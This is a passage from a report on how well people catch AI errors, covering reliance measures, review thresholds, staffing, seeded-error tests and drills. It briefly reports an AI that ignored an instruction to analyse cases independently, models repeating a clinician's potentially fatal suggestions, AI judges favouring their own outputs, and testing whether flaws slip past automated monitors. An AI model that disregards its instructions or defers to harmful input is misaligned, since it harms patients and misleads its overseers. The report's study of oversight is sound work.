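The figures in the first row differ tenfold, but those in the last row are the same. The lung AI was wrong in 2.3% of readings and CORA in 12.5% of decisions. The pathologists were also less likely to have been right on their own when their AI was wrong, so they had fewer right answers to lose. The exact match is partly luck, because it rests on few cases. The designs also differ. Chanda's physicians gave both answers in one sitting, while the pathologists' two readings were weeks apart and could differ for reasons unrelated to the AI.

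The 7% that Rosbach and colleagues report is also a share of all estimates. Their AI made substantial errors on about half the images, so the experts had many more chances to follow bad advice. The task also affects the rate, because a small change can move an estimate close to 25% across the threshold. A hospital that quotes only the share of all decisions may conclude that its doctors resist bad advice, even though the share is low because its AI rarely gives any.

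### Anchoring and time pressure

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer or number one sees. A reviewer can reject an AI's figure and still move towards it. Researchers measure this with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (AI's estimate − initial estimate)

If a credit analyst puts a borrower's risk of default at 10%, sees an AI estimate of 20% and settles on 15%, the analyst has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the analyst ignored the AI, and 1 means the analyst adopted its figure.

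Rosbach and colleagues estimated by regression that, in their final figures, the experts gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. Averaging two equally good estimates is sensible, so these weights alone do not show a bias. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though they moved less in those cases.

Reviewers can also anchor on their own first answer. In Chanda's study, physicians committed to an answer before they saw CORA's. In 61 of the 171 cases where they were initially wrong and CORA was right, they did not end with the right answer. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so it cannot show how much the order mattered.

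Half the images in the tumour-cell study came with a ten-second countdown. Under time pressure, the weight participants gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Wrong advice turned a right estimate into a wrong one in 19 of 280 cases both with and without the countdown, but the resulting errors were larger with it, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. That difference is uncertain because there were so few of these errors. Rosbach and colleagues note that time pressure has reduced reliance on automation in some other studies, and that pathologists usually face a backlog of cases rather than a countdown on each one.

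### Rare errors and fading attention

Reviewers may miss more errors simply because errors are rare. This is partly sensible, since reviewers should require stronger evidence before flagging a decision when errors are rare. If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, the insurer's handlers should catch only 41% of errors when 2% of the system's decisions are wrong. If 30% were wrong, as in the main part of the Dratsch experiment, equally skilled handlers should catch 83%.

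When errors are rare, reviewers also get less practice at spotting them. A handler who checks 50 decisions a day meets about one error a day if 2% are wrong, but only about one a month if 0.1% are. At the lower rate, the handler has little chance to learn what errors look like or to notice that their checking has become careless.

How often reviewers catch AI errors can depend more on the type of task than on how rare the errors are. In the lung trial, when pathologists had to decide whether a biopsy showed a primary tumour or one that had spread from elsewhere, the AI was wrong in 24 readings (2.3%), and they still reached the right diagnosis in 13 of them. When they had to identify the organ where a tumour began, the AI was wrong almost twice as often, but they were right in only 7 of the 56 readings it got wrong. These are small numbers from eight people, but they are a reason not to use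 one catch rate for every task.

Fading attention is a different problem because it can develop during a shift even if the error rate stays constant. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. Control-room operators are exposed to this decline because they spend long periods watching a process run normally. A tired operator may see less, which lowers d′, or may still notice odd readings but hesitate to act on them, which raises c. Chanda's sessions were designed to last 20 to 30 minutes, so they cannot show how a reviewer performs in the eighth hour of a night shift.

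### Undue distrust

Reviewers can do as much damage by rejecting correct output as by accepting wrong output. For *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 17 radiologists in Singapore to read 500 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, first alone and then, after a month's break, with AI. At its reference setting, the AI flagged 199 of the 250 cancers. When reading these 199 cases with the AI's help, consultants still reported no cancer in 20% of their readings, and junior residents in 28%.

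The rates below come from the published counts in three of the studies. An AI error counts as caught if the doctor's final answer was right, and a correct output counts as overridden if the final answer was wrong.

| | AI wrong | Catch rate | False override rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% | 34% | 10% | 0.84 | +0.84 |
| Guo and colleagues | 2.3% | 22% | 7% | 0.72 | +1.14 |
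| Goh and colleagues | 14.8% | 45% | 13% | 0.98 | +0.62 |

The positive values of c mean that all three groups leaned towards accepting the AI's answer. But wrong overrides still outnumbered missed errors, by 67 to 61 in the first study, 344 to 94 in the second and about 970 to 690 in the third, because correct outputs were so much more common that rejecting even a small share of them produced many mistakes.

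The low values of d′ mean the doctors were poor at telling the AI's errors from its correct answers, although pooling people and cases of varying difficulty lowers the figure somewhat. If every wrong diagnosis were equally harmful, the formula in the last section would put the pathologists' best criterion above 5, which means they should almost never have objected.

Reviewers can wrongly override AI for reasons other than distrust. In 324 of their 344 wrong overrides, the pathologists had also been wrong without the AI, and correct advice did not change the outcome. They may have doubted the AI or been too sure of themselves. The Singapore radiologists saw risk scores with several possible cut-offs, so some may have trusted the score but applied a stricter one.

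Experience has no consistent effect. In the tumour-cell study, more experienced experts relied less on the AI, which protects them from bad advice but can also lead them to ignore good advice. In Singapore, consultants dismissed fewer correctly flagged cancers than residents.

Distrust may also explain why access to GPT-4, a large language model, made little difference to physicians' scores in a trial that Sánchez reviews. Fifty physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggest that physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test this.

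Wrong overrides also happen in routine work. In the Moscow hospitals, the 16 wrong overrides made up 4.5% of the reports that differed from the AI's result. That is a much smaller share than in the experiments, although not every differing report was a response to the AI.

### People and AI together compared with either alone

In each of the three studies in the table, the AI alone was more accurate than the doctors using it, with 87.5% against 82.6% for CORA, 97.7% against 91.7% for the lung AI, and 85.2% against 80.4% for the mammography AI.

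*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g measures the difference in performance in standard deviations.

People working with an AI did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI. On photographs of birds, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also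 better at judging when to trust the AI.

In October 2026 the same team published an update, which covers generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had also tested the AI alone. The team's checks on the agents' work were small.

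A deployer cannot decide whether to keep its reviewers from these averages alone, because the results vary widely between experiments and accuracy counts all mistakes equally. On Chanda's counts, the physicians' review would be worthwhile if a missed AI error did more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a wrong override, leaving aside the cost of their time. For the pathologists, the ratio would have to exceed 13. If the law requires a person to decide, the relevant comparison is with people working alone, and people did better with AI than alone in all three studies.

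### Banks and control rooms

The detailed counts above all come from experiments on doctors. None tested loan officers, anti-money-laundering analysts or grid operators, so banks and grid companies should measure their own reviewers' error rates.

Measuring how often reviewers are wrong is harder in finance than in medicine, because many wrong overrides are never discovered. If a loan officer approves an application that the system rejected, the bank later learns whether the borrower repaid. If the officer refuses one that the system approved, the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Similarly, an analyst who dismisses a correct money-laundering alert may never hear of the mistake. Comparing default rates on overridden and accepted decisions can also mislead, since officers may override mainly in difficult cases.

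In a control room, intervening changes the outcome. If an operator overrides the system and cuts power to a district, nobody can observe whether the grid would have stayed stable without the cut. The *Royal Majesty* and the paper mills described earlier show that operators of older automation have trusted it both too much and too little, but such cases cannot show how often operators make either error.

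### From simulated cases to daily work

In simulated cases, researchers know the right answer and can compare the same person's judgement with and without AI. This makes simulations good evidence that wrong advice can lead capable reviewers to give up a right answer, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens in daily work.

Experiments could overstate or understate how many AI errors reviewers catch in daily work. In daily work, errors are rarer and reviewers get interrupted and tired, all of which could lower the catch rate. A short experiment also cannot show whether reviewers lose skill over months of using AI. But daily work also provides information that experiments leave out. The ultrasound readers saw isolated still images, and Chanda's physicians were told not to consult colleagues or textbooks. A doctor with a real patient can ask questions, order another test or wait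 to see what happens.

The mix of cases can also change whether reviewers look too sceptical of AI. In the Singapore test, where half the mammograms showed cancer, radiologists with AI missed 36% of cancers and raised false alarms on 3.5% of the other mammograms. The AI alone missed 20% and raised false alarms on 9.2%. For every 1,000 mammograms, the radiologists missed 77 more cancers than the AI and raised 29 fewer false alarms, which makes them look far too sceptical. In a screening programme with six cancers per 1,000 women, the same rates would mean about one more missed cancer and 57 fewer false alarms, which some programmes might accept. But the rates might change, because radiologists who see cancer in only about one in 170 mammograms may need more evidence before they report it.

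## Deciding which cases people review and how they review them

A deployer has to decide which cases a person will review, and whether that person judges each case before or after seeing the AI's answer. The choice of cases limits the share of the system's errors that reviewers can catch.

### Four ways to choose cases

Each of the four common rules lets some errors through, however good the reviewers are.

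| Cases that people review | Errors that they can never catch |
|---|---|
| Every case | Errors that a reviewer cannot recognise from the material available |
| A random share | Errors outside the sample |
| Low-confidence cases | Errors that the system makes with high confidence |
| High-consequence cases | Errors in cases that seem minor, including serious cases that the system mistook for minor ones |

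Reviewing every case can leave very little time for each one. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline marks.

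Reviewing a random 5% of cases will catch at most about 5% of the errors, so it offers little protection. Its value is in measuring how often the system is wrong across all cases, including those where its confidence is high.

AI systems are often wrong even when they are confident. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records. A typical question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and each system also had to state its confidence. In the half of cases where they were most confident, the systems were still wrong between 16% and 26% of the time. If people reviewed only the other half, they would miss about 30% of the errors made by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 38% of those made by OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

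Some deployers hide doubtful outputs instead, so that people decide those cases unaided. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with hospital clinicians from nine US states. Hiding doubtful outputs reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, where a clinician misses a problem. Some clinicians may have taken a missing output as a sign that nothing was wrong.

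Choosing cases for review by their consequences fails when the system gets those consequences wrong. Suppose a bank reviews every loan above €1 million, and its system misreads an application for €1.2 million as one for €120,000. The error makes the case dangerous and also puts it below the review threshold, so it never reaches a reviewer. The bank should therefore take the loan amount from a source other than the AI's output.

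Since the rules miss different errors, a deployer can combine them by reviewing low-confidence cases, high-consequence cases and a small random sample of the rest.

### Setting a confidence threshold

A deployer can choose which outputs to review without trusting the system's stated confidence. The deployer can group outputs by stated confidence, have experts check a random sample from each group, and review the groups where the measured error rate is high enough to justify the cost of review.

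The insurer's system from the earlier sections makes 2,000 errors in 100,000 claims. Its handlers catch 60% of errors and wrongly override 1% of correct decisions, and a missed error costs five times as much as a wrong override (M = 5V). If each review costs 0.05 V, the break-even condition is met only where more than 2% of decisions are wrong.

| System's stated confidence | Claims | Error rate | Errors | Net gain from review |
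|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 5,000 | 14% | 700 | +1,807 V |
| 70% to 90% | 15,000 | 4% | 600 | +906 V |
| 90% to 98% | 30,000 | 1% | 300 | −897 V |
| Above 98% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 400 | −1,796 V |

The insurer should set the threshold at 90%. Compared with no review, reviewing the 20,000 claims below 90% gains 2,713 V, while reviewing every claim gains only 20 V.

Reviewing fewer claims produces this saving, but handlers now catch 780 of the 2,000 errors, or 39%, compared with 60% when they reviewed every claim. They miss 520 errors in the claims they review, and another 700 are in claims that nobody reviews. If some of those 700 could be disastrous, the insurer needs a separate rule that sends such claims to a handler regardless of the system's confidence.

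The calculation also assumes that handlers catch 60% of errors in every band. Low-confidence claims may be harder for people too, so the insurer should measure the catch rate on those claims. But 6.5% of the claims in the new queue are wrong, rather than 2%, so handlers get more practice at spotting errors.

The high-confidence bands need the largest samples because their errors are rare. If experts check 400 claims from the top band and find three errors, the true error rate could be as high as 1.9% (the upper 95% confidence limit), just under the threshold. The next band needs about 600 claims because its error rate is closer to 2%.

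### Equal accuracy, unequal review

The READY method of Chatrath and colleagues turns the choice of threshold into a formal test. The deployer sets a reliability target, meaning the share of cases that must end up right after any review. It uses half of its test cases to find the threshold that meets the target with the least review. It then fixes that threshold and tries it on the other half. The system qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence limit on its reliability there reaches the target. Reliability has two parts:

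reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases) + (share reviewed × accuracy after review)

As the first section noted, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 differed in accuracy by only 0.3 points. To qualify at the 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Sonnet 5 was right on about 84% of the audits that its threshold let through without review, and GPT-5.4 on about 78%.

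No clinicians reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that 90% of reviewed audits would end up right, and calculated that Sonnet 5 would need at least 68% to qualify and GPT-5.4 at least 80.5%. Reviewers may not reach even 68%, because roughly half the audits in Sonnet 5's review queue were wrong before review. If reviewers caught 45% of errors and wrongly overrode 13% of correct answers, as the Singapore radiologists did, only about 65% would end up right and Sonnet 5 would not qualify.

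The target was also low, since the best systems were right 75.7% of the time without any review. At a target of 85%, people had to review more than 90% of cases for every system.

A threshold that works on past cases can fail on new ones. Chatrath and colleagues therefore aimed five percentage points above the target when choosing each threshold. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of thresholds chosen with this margin passed the second test, compared with 46% of those chosen without it. One system, GLM-5.2, needed human review of only 10.9% of cases and reached 76.2% on the second half, but failed because its lower confidence limit was 72.5%.

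Some systems give a deployer few confidence thresholds to choose from. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five levels of confidence, and it could meet the target only if people reviewed every case. With so few thresholds, the amount of review jumps sharply from one to the next, which can distort a comparison made at a single target. A deployer should therefore compare systems at several targets before choosing one because it needs less review.

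### Checking that reviewers have time

The insurer's threshold sends 20,000 claims a year to its handlers, and the random samples from the two confident bands add 1,000. Over 250 working days, that is 84 claims a day. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, reviewing them all takes 16.8 hours a day. A handler who spends six hours of each shift on reviews can finish 30 claims, so the insurer needs 2.8 handlers on average.

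Three handlers, who can review 90 claims a day, would not be enough. If claims arrive at random, more than 90 will come in on about one day in four, and with one handler away the team could review only 60. Four handlers can review 120 a day, or 90 when one is away. Reviewing all 100,000 claims would take 14 handlers, before any allowance for busy days or leave.

The insurer also has to decide in advance what happens when the queue is too long. If a storm doubled it to 168 claims, four handlers would have less than nine minutes for each. They could work faster and probably miss more errors, or claims could wait. Releasing unreviewed claims would raise the share of errors that nobody sees, so a manager should make that decision openly rather than leave handlers to make it claim by claim under pressure.

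Reviewers may also take longer if they assess a case before consulting the AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found that physicians averaged 688 seconds per case when they wrote their own assessment first and 631 seconds when they consulted the AI from the start, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Judging before, after or alongside the AI

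In that trial, 70 US physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4. Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% if they gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's, and 85% if they saw the AI's first. The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points.

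The trial therefore provides no evidence that judging first makes the final answer more accurate. Judging first is still useful because it gives the deployer a record of unaided answers, which it needs to calculate RAIR and RSR.

Reviewers' opinions can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues had told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested this influence with 21 versions of eight AI models on 61 published cases. When the prompt included a clinician's list of possible diagnoses that left out the correct one, the models became less likely to include the correct diagnosis in their own lists, by 5.4 percentage points on average and 29.8 for GPT-4o. Some models that spent more effort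 on reasoning showed almost no drop. To get two independent opinions, a deployer should record the reviewer's judgement before the reviewer sees the AI's answer, and keep that judgement out of the AI's input.

The French study *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* by Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite order, in which the reviewer sees another reading first. Four radiologists each reviewed mammograms from 220 women, with marks from either an AI or another radiologist. Their final decisions were right 85.0% of the time after a human reading but only 80.8% after an AI one, mainly because the AI raised more false alarms. In a screening programme where 0.6% of women have cancer, radiologists would recall an estimated 208 women per 1,000 for further tests after an AI reading, compared with 168 after a human one.

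The radiologists were more willing to disagree with the AI than with a colleague. When the first reading was equally wrong, their odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. But they also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, and none that a colleague had marked. One would expect both results if they needed less evidence to reject the AI's opinion. Telling them whether the first reader was an AI or a person raised their reported correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. The test contained far more cancers than routine screening does, so the comparisons are more reliable than the rates.

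In a third arrangement, the AI and a radiologist read each mammogram independently, and other radiologists settle disagreements, a step called arbitration. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, cited by Sossavi and colleagues, an AI replaced the second radiologist. The AI and one radiologist found about as many cancers with half as many independent human readings, but arbitration increased by 38%. In another evaluation they cite, total human readings fell by 41% while arbitration rose by 11%.

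A hospital has to staff the arbitration as well as the readings. If 50 of every 1,000 mammograms went to arbitration before the change, a 38% increase would add 19. The AI would save 1,000 readings, so the hospital would still save time unless each arbitration took as long as dozens of readings. The hospital could avoid arbitration by recalling every woman whom either reader flags, but it would then send many more healthy women for further tests.

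Independent reading does not remove bias from the final decision. Sossavi and colleagues also cite evidence from ScreenTrustCAD that radiologists in these discussions gave the AI's flags less weight than a colleague's. Hiding whether the AI or a colleague raised each flag might prevent this, but the French result suggests it could also make people less likely to correct the AI's mistakes.

### What people can add to a more accurate system

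If a system is much more accurate than its reviewer, asking the reviewer to repeat its work may do little good. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a large gap in accuracy between physicians and MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents to question a simulated patient, order tests and discuss the diagnosis. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult published cases, while generalist physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

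If a physician's errors on the difficult cases were independent of the system's, only the physician would be right in about 6% of them, and only the system would be right in 53%. A physician who overrode the system at every disagreement would therefore introduce far more errors than they corrected.

These results do not show that physicians have nothing to add. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that specialists and medical teams, who usually handle such difficult cases, did not take part. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) explains that another AI agent supplied the details of each case from existing records, but a real patient may reveal something that no record contains. The study also compared physicians with the system rather than testing how well they review its answers.

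A reviewer can contribute facts that the system lacks. In a study of AMIE, a Google chatbot that interviews patients before an appointment, physicians made more practical and cost-effective plans than the chatbot did. Libnanews' *AMIE* points out that the chatbot had neither the full medical record nor a physical examination. Similarly, a grid operator may know from a phone call that a crew is working on a line that the system is about to switch back on.

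People can also have the authority to stop the system. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a physician watched each AMIE conversation live and had to interrupt if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, if the AI caused the patient significant distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. With clear criteria like these, the supervisor doesn't have to judge every answer. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that none of the 98 conversations had to be stopped, although the researchers flagged one invented statement and gave clarification in five cases. With so few conversations, the true share that need stopping could still be as high as 3%. Having a physician watch every conversation takes a lot of staff time.

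A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI system can still check its inputs. A nurse can notice that a scan belongs to another patient, and a loan officer can compare the income on a payslip with the figure the system used. These checks matter because even an accurate system can give a bad answer if its input is wrong.

If the system is clearly more accurate than its reviewers, the deployer should ask them to object when they have information the system lacked, find a wrong input or see that a stop criterion applies. Simply disagreeing with its answer is a weaker reason to override it.

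### When an automated checker can screen first

A second AI system can check far more cases than people can and send the suspicious ones to a human reviewer. This works best when the evidence of an error is available and easy to compare with the output, as when a total does not match an invoice.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five AI models as checkers of restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The models were always shown the evidence against each wrong recommendation, and they caught at least 99% of the errors. But some also rejected many correct recommendations. When the recommendation came with a more detailed account of how the AI had supposedly checked it, the worst model's false rejection rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates of two more advanced models barely changed. Labelling which restaurant each piece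 of evidence described reduced false rejections but did not eliminate them. The experiment did not test errors that the evidence could not reveal.

The rate of false rejections determines whether the insurer could use such a checker on the 80,000 claims its handlers do not review, which contain 700 errors. A checker that catches 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct decisions would add about 2,000 claims a year to the queue, or eight a day. Around 21% of the added claims would be wrong, well above the 2% error rate at which review is worthwhile. But if the checker flagged 58% of correct decisions, it would add about 186 claims a day, more than the four handlers can review in total.

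Like a human reviewer, the checker may share the system's blind spots, especially if the two learned from similar data or work from the same unclear documents. Chen and colleagues note that AI judges tend to rate their own outputs more highly than others', so using the same model for both jobs is especially risky. If the insurer's checker caught only 10% of the 700 confident errors because of shared blind spots, 630 would still get through.

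Asking the same model several times has a similar weakness. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half the runs. Before this filter, the models repeated an average of 32% of the potentially fatal steps that a misleading clinician had suggested, and after it they repeated 5%. The filter removes occasional mistakes but not those a model makes every time.

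Deployers therefore need to give a checker the same test as a human reviewer, using errors that their own system has made. Even then, people should keep reviewing a random sample of the cases the checker passes, because those cases will include the errors that both systems miss.

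## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

Many deployers rely on people to check AI systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a safety control that itself needs validating.

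Asking reviewers whether AI output is safe is a poor substitute for testing whether they catch errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and some of the drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, yet the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the wrong drafts unedited. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they missed two thirds of the wrong drafts on average. Some must therefore have edited a draft without fixing its error, so a deployer that counts every edit as a caught error will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

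Four procedures give better evidence, and each has a different blind spot.

| Procedure | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | The catch rate for known types of error during normal work | Types of error that nobody thought to seed |
| Blind re-review of a random sample | Missed errors and wrong overrides in real cases | Very rare errors, and those that the second examiner also misses |
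| Judgement recorded before the AI output | How far the output changes the reviewer's answer | Whether either answer is right |
| Simulator drills | Whether staff notice a failure and stop it in time | Everyday attention, because staff in a drill expect trouble |

### Seeded errors

A seeded test has five steps:

1. Collect errors that the system has actually made, and confirm the right answer to each.
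2. Add correct outputs of similar difficulty, so that the test also measures false overrides.
3. Give each case a fictitious identity, block its result from leaving the review system, and slip it into the queue at a random time.
4. Record whether the reviewer corrected the fault itself.
5. Withdraw the case once the decision is final, and tell the reviewer the result.

The planted errors should include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the best reviewer may simply have objected more often than the others. The seven errors that no reviewer caught were all pieces of information that Litvak had deleted. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, suggests that clinicians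 also find omissions especially hard to spot, because they have to recognise what is absent.

What a seeded error tests depends on where it enters the process. If the insurer from the earlier sections puts errors straight into its handlers' queue, the handlers catch 60%. If it inserts them before the rule that selects claims for review, each with the confidence score the system originally gave it, the test also covers that rule and the share caught falls to about 39%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes the second kind of test for AI developers, measuring the share of seeded flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers.

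A deployer with few recorded errors may have to invent some to test its reviewers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article on AI in software security, gives a way to check whether invented errors are a fair test. The deployer divides the reviewers' miss rate on the system's own errors by their miss rate on errors from another source. If reviewers miss 40% of the system's errors and 25% of the invented ones, the ratio is 1.6. A ratio above 1 suggests that the reviewers share some of the system's blind spots, and that a test using only invented errors would overstate how well they catch the system's errors.

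### Blind re-review

For a blind re-review, the deployer draws a random sample of finished cases and removes the AI output, the first reviewer's decision and any marks that either left. A second reviewer judges each case from the original material. If the two reviewers' answers differ, a third person settles the case without knowing who gave which answer.

The sample has to include cases that the first reviewer accepted. Suppose the insurer samples 1,000 claims from its handlers' queue, where 6.5% of the system's decisions are wrong. The sample will contain about 65 system errors, 26 of which the handlers missed, and about nine correct decisions that they overrode. If the insurer re-examined only the overridden claims, it would find the nine wrong overrides but none of the missed errors.

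Re-reviewing 1,000 claims at 12 minutes each takes 200 hours, while 65 seeded errors would take the handlers 13 hours and give a similarly precise catch rate. But the 65 errors in the random sample are real, occur in their natural proportions, and may include types nobody would have thought to seed. The insurer also needs a sample of the claims no handler reviewed.

Knowing the outcome can change a second examiner's judgement. In breast screening, estimates of the share of cancers that readers miss range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the person re-examining an old mammogram knows that a cancer appeared later.

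The second examiner can also be wrong. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, asked five experts to read the same mammograms twice under identical conditions. The median sensitivity was 70% both times, but agreement between the two sets of ratings was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A single disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the first reviewer made a mistake, and rates over many cases are more dependable.

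### Judgement before the AI output

The deployer can hide the AI output on a random tenth of cases until the reviewer has entered an answer and a confidence level. The software locks that entry, reveals the output and records the reviewer's final answer. Once a blind re-review or a later outcome has established the right answer, the deployer can calculate RAIR and RSR, the two measures of reliance described earlier. Without a known right answer, the deployer can measure only how often reviewers change their minds.

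Ghanem recommends tracking what share of decisions have such a record, and how often the reviewer's first judgement differs from the machine's. If reviewers almost never disagree with a system known to make errors, they may be seeing its output early or missing the same things it does. Ghanem predicts that reviewers will miss more of what the machine misses if they see its output first, but has not tested this.

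Reviewers may look harder than usual when they have to commit to an answer, so the deployer should compare final accuracy on these cases with accuracy on the rest. The method also works only for cases that reviewers can judge without seeing the AI's output. A radiologist can read a scan without the AI's marks, but a physician checking a drafted reply would have to write down what the reply should contain before opening the draft.

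### Simulator drills

In a drill, staff work on a copy of their normal system while a trainer introduces a failure. A grid operator might see a line's load frozen at an old value while the AI recommends sending more power through it. The trainer records when someone notices, what they do and how long they take to stop the system, then reviews the recording with the staff. Some drills should contain no fault, so that staff can't pass by shutting everything down at the first odd reading.

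Ghanem wants organisations to log such drills and to check that staff can stop the system before the harm occurs. Timing each stage separately helps show where the delay arises. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* divides the delay into the time from an AI agent's action to a monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a remedy. If a control room takes ten minutes to stop a faulty system, the cause may be a slow alarm, an operator with too many alarms to read, or a shutdown procedure that staff have forgotten.

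Ghanem's article is conceptual and reports no drill results. Drills are also too few to give a reliable failure rate. A crew that passes all six of its drills in a year could still fail up to 39% of the time.

### Choosing tests for a hospital, a bank and a control room

A hospital can seed errors into work that staff do in batches, such as screening mammograms that radiologists read hours or days after the appointment. Seeding is dangerous in an emergency department, where a team might start preparing for a patient who does not exist and keep a real one waiting. Emergency departments should rely instead on blind re-review and on practice sessions away from patients.

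Banks and insurers are well suited to seeding errors, because their cases are mostly documents and they can block a payment before it goes out. They also need blind re-review of refused loans, because a refused loan has no repayment record to show whether the refusal was wrong. Credit analysts can easily record their judgements first, by estimating a borrower's risk before they see the AI's figure.

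A control room should not seed false readings into live operations, because an operator who believes one might cut power to a district. It should use drills for rare emergencies and blind re-review for routine decisions. In a blind re-review, an experienced operator sees the readings recorded before a past decision, without the AI's advice, and says what they would have done.

### Evidence from airports and breast screening

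Many airports seed errors continuously with threat image projection software, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's belongings and gives the screener feedback on the response. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of these images. Earlier studies it cites found rates of about 80% and 90%.

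The rate for real weapons is probably lower. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the projected images, they considered 34% unrealistic, after an adjustment for the extra missed images in the sample. Some weapons appeared to pass through another object, and others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Such images should be easier to spot than a real threat. The scores are more useful for comparing screeners, since those who detect more projected images also do better in certification tests.

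Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured how the share of cancers radiologists miss changes when they know they are being tested and see many more cancers than usual. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. The group missed 30% of the cancers. In a later laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, six of the same radiologists missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed at work.

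Evans and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the rarity of cancer in daily work, a cause of missed errors discussed earlier. The two settings also differed in other ways, so the study cannot isolate the effect of rarity. Whatever the cause, an announced test full of errors could make a deployer's reviewers look much better than they are.

Breast screening services nevertheless use announced tests, because real cancers are too rare to assess each reader quickly. All breast screening readers in the UK must take part in the PERFORMS scheme, which offers a set of 60 cases twice a year, according to an abstract by Yan Chen and colleagues in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*. In 2021 the organisers added an optional set designed to reduce unnecessary recalls, which are the equivalent of false overrides. In an earlier abstract for the *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting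 2016*, Chen reported that 726 experienced readers detected 85.8% of the cancers in one difficult set, while 59 new readers detected 72.4%.

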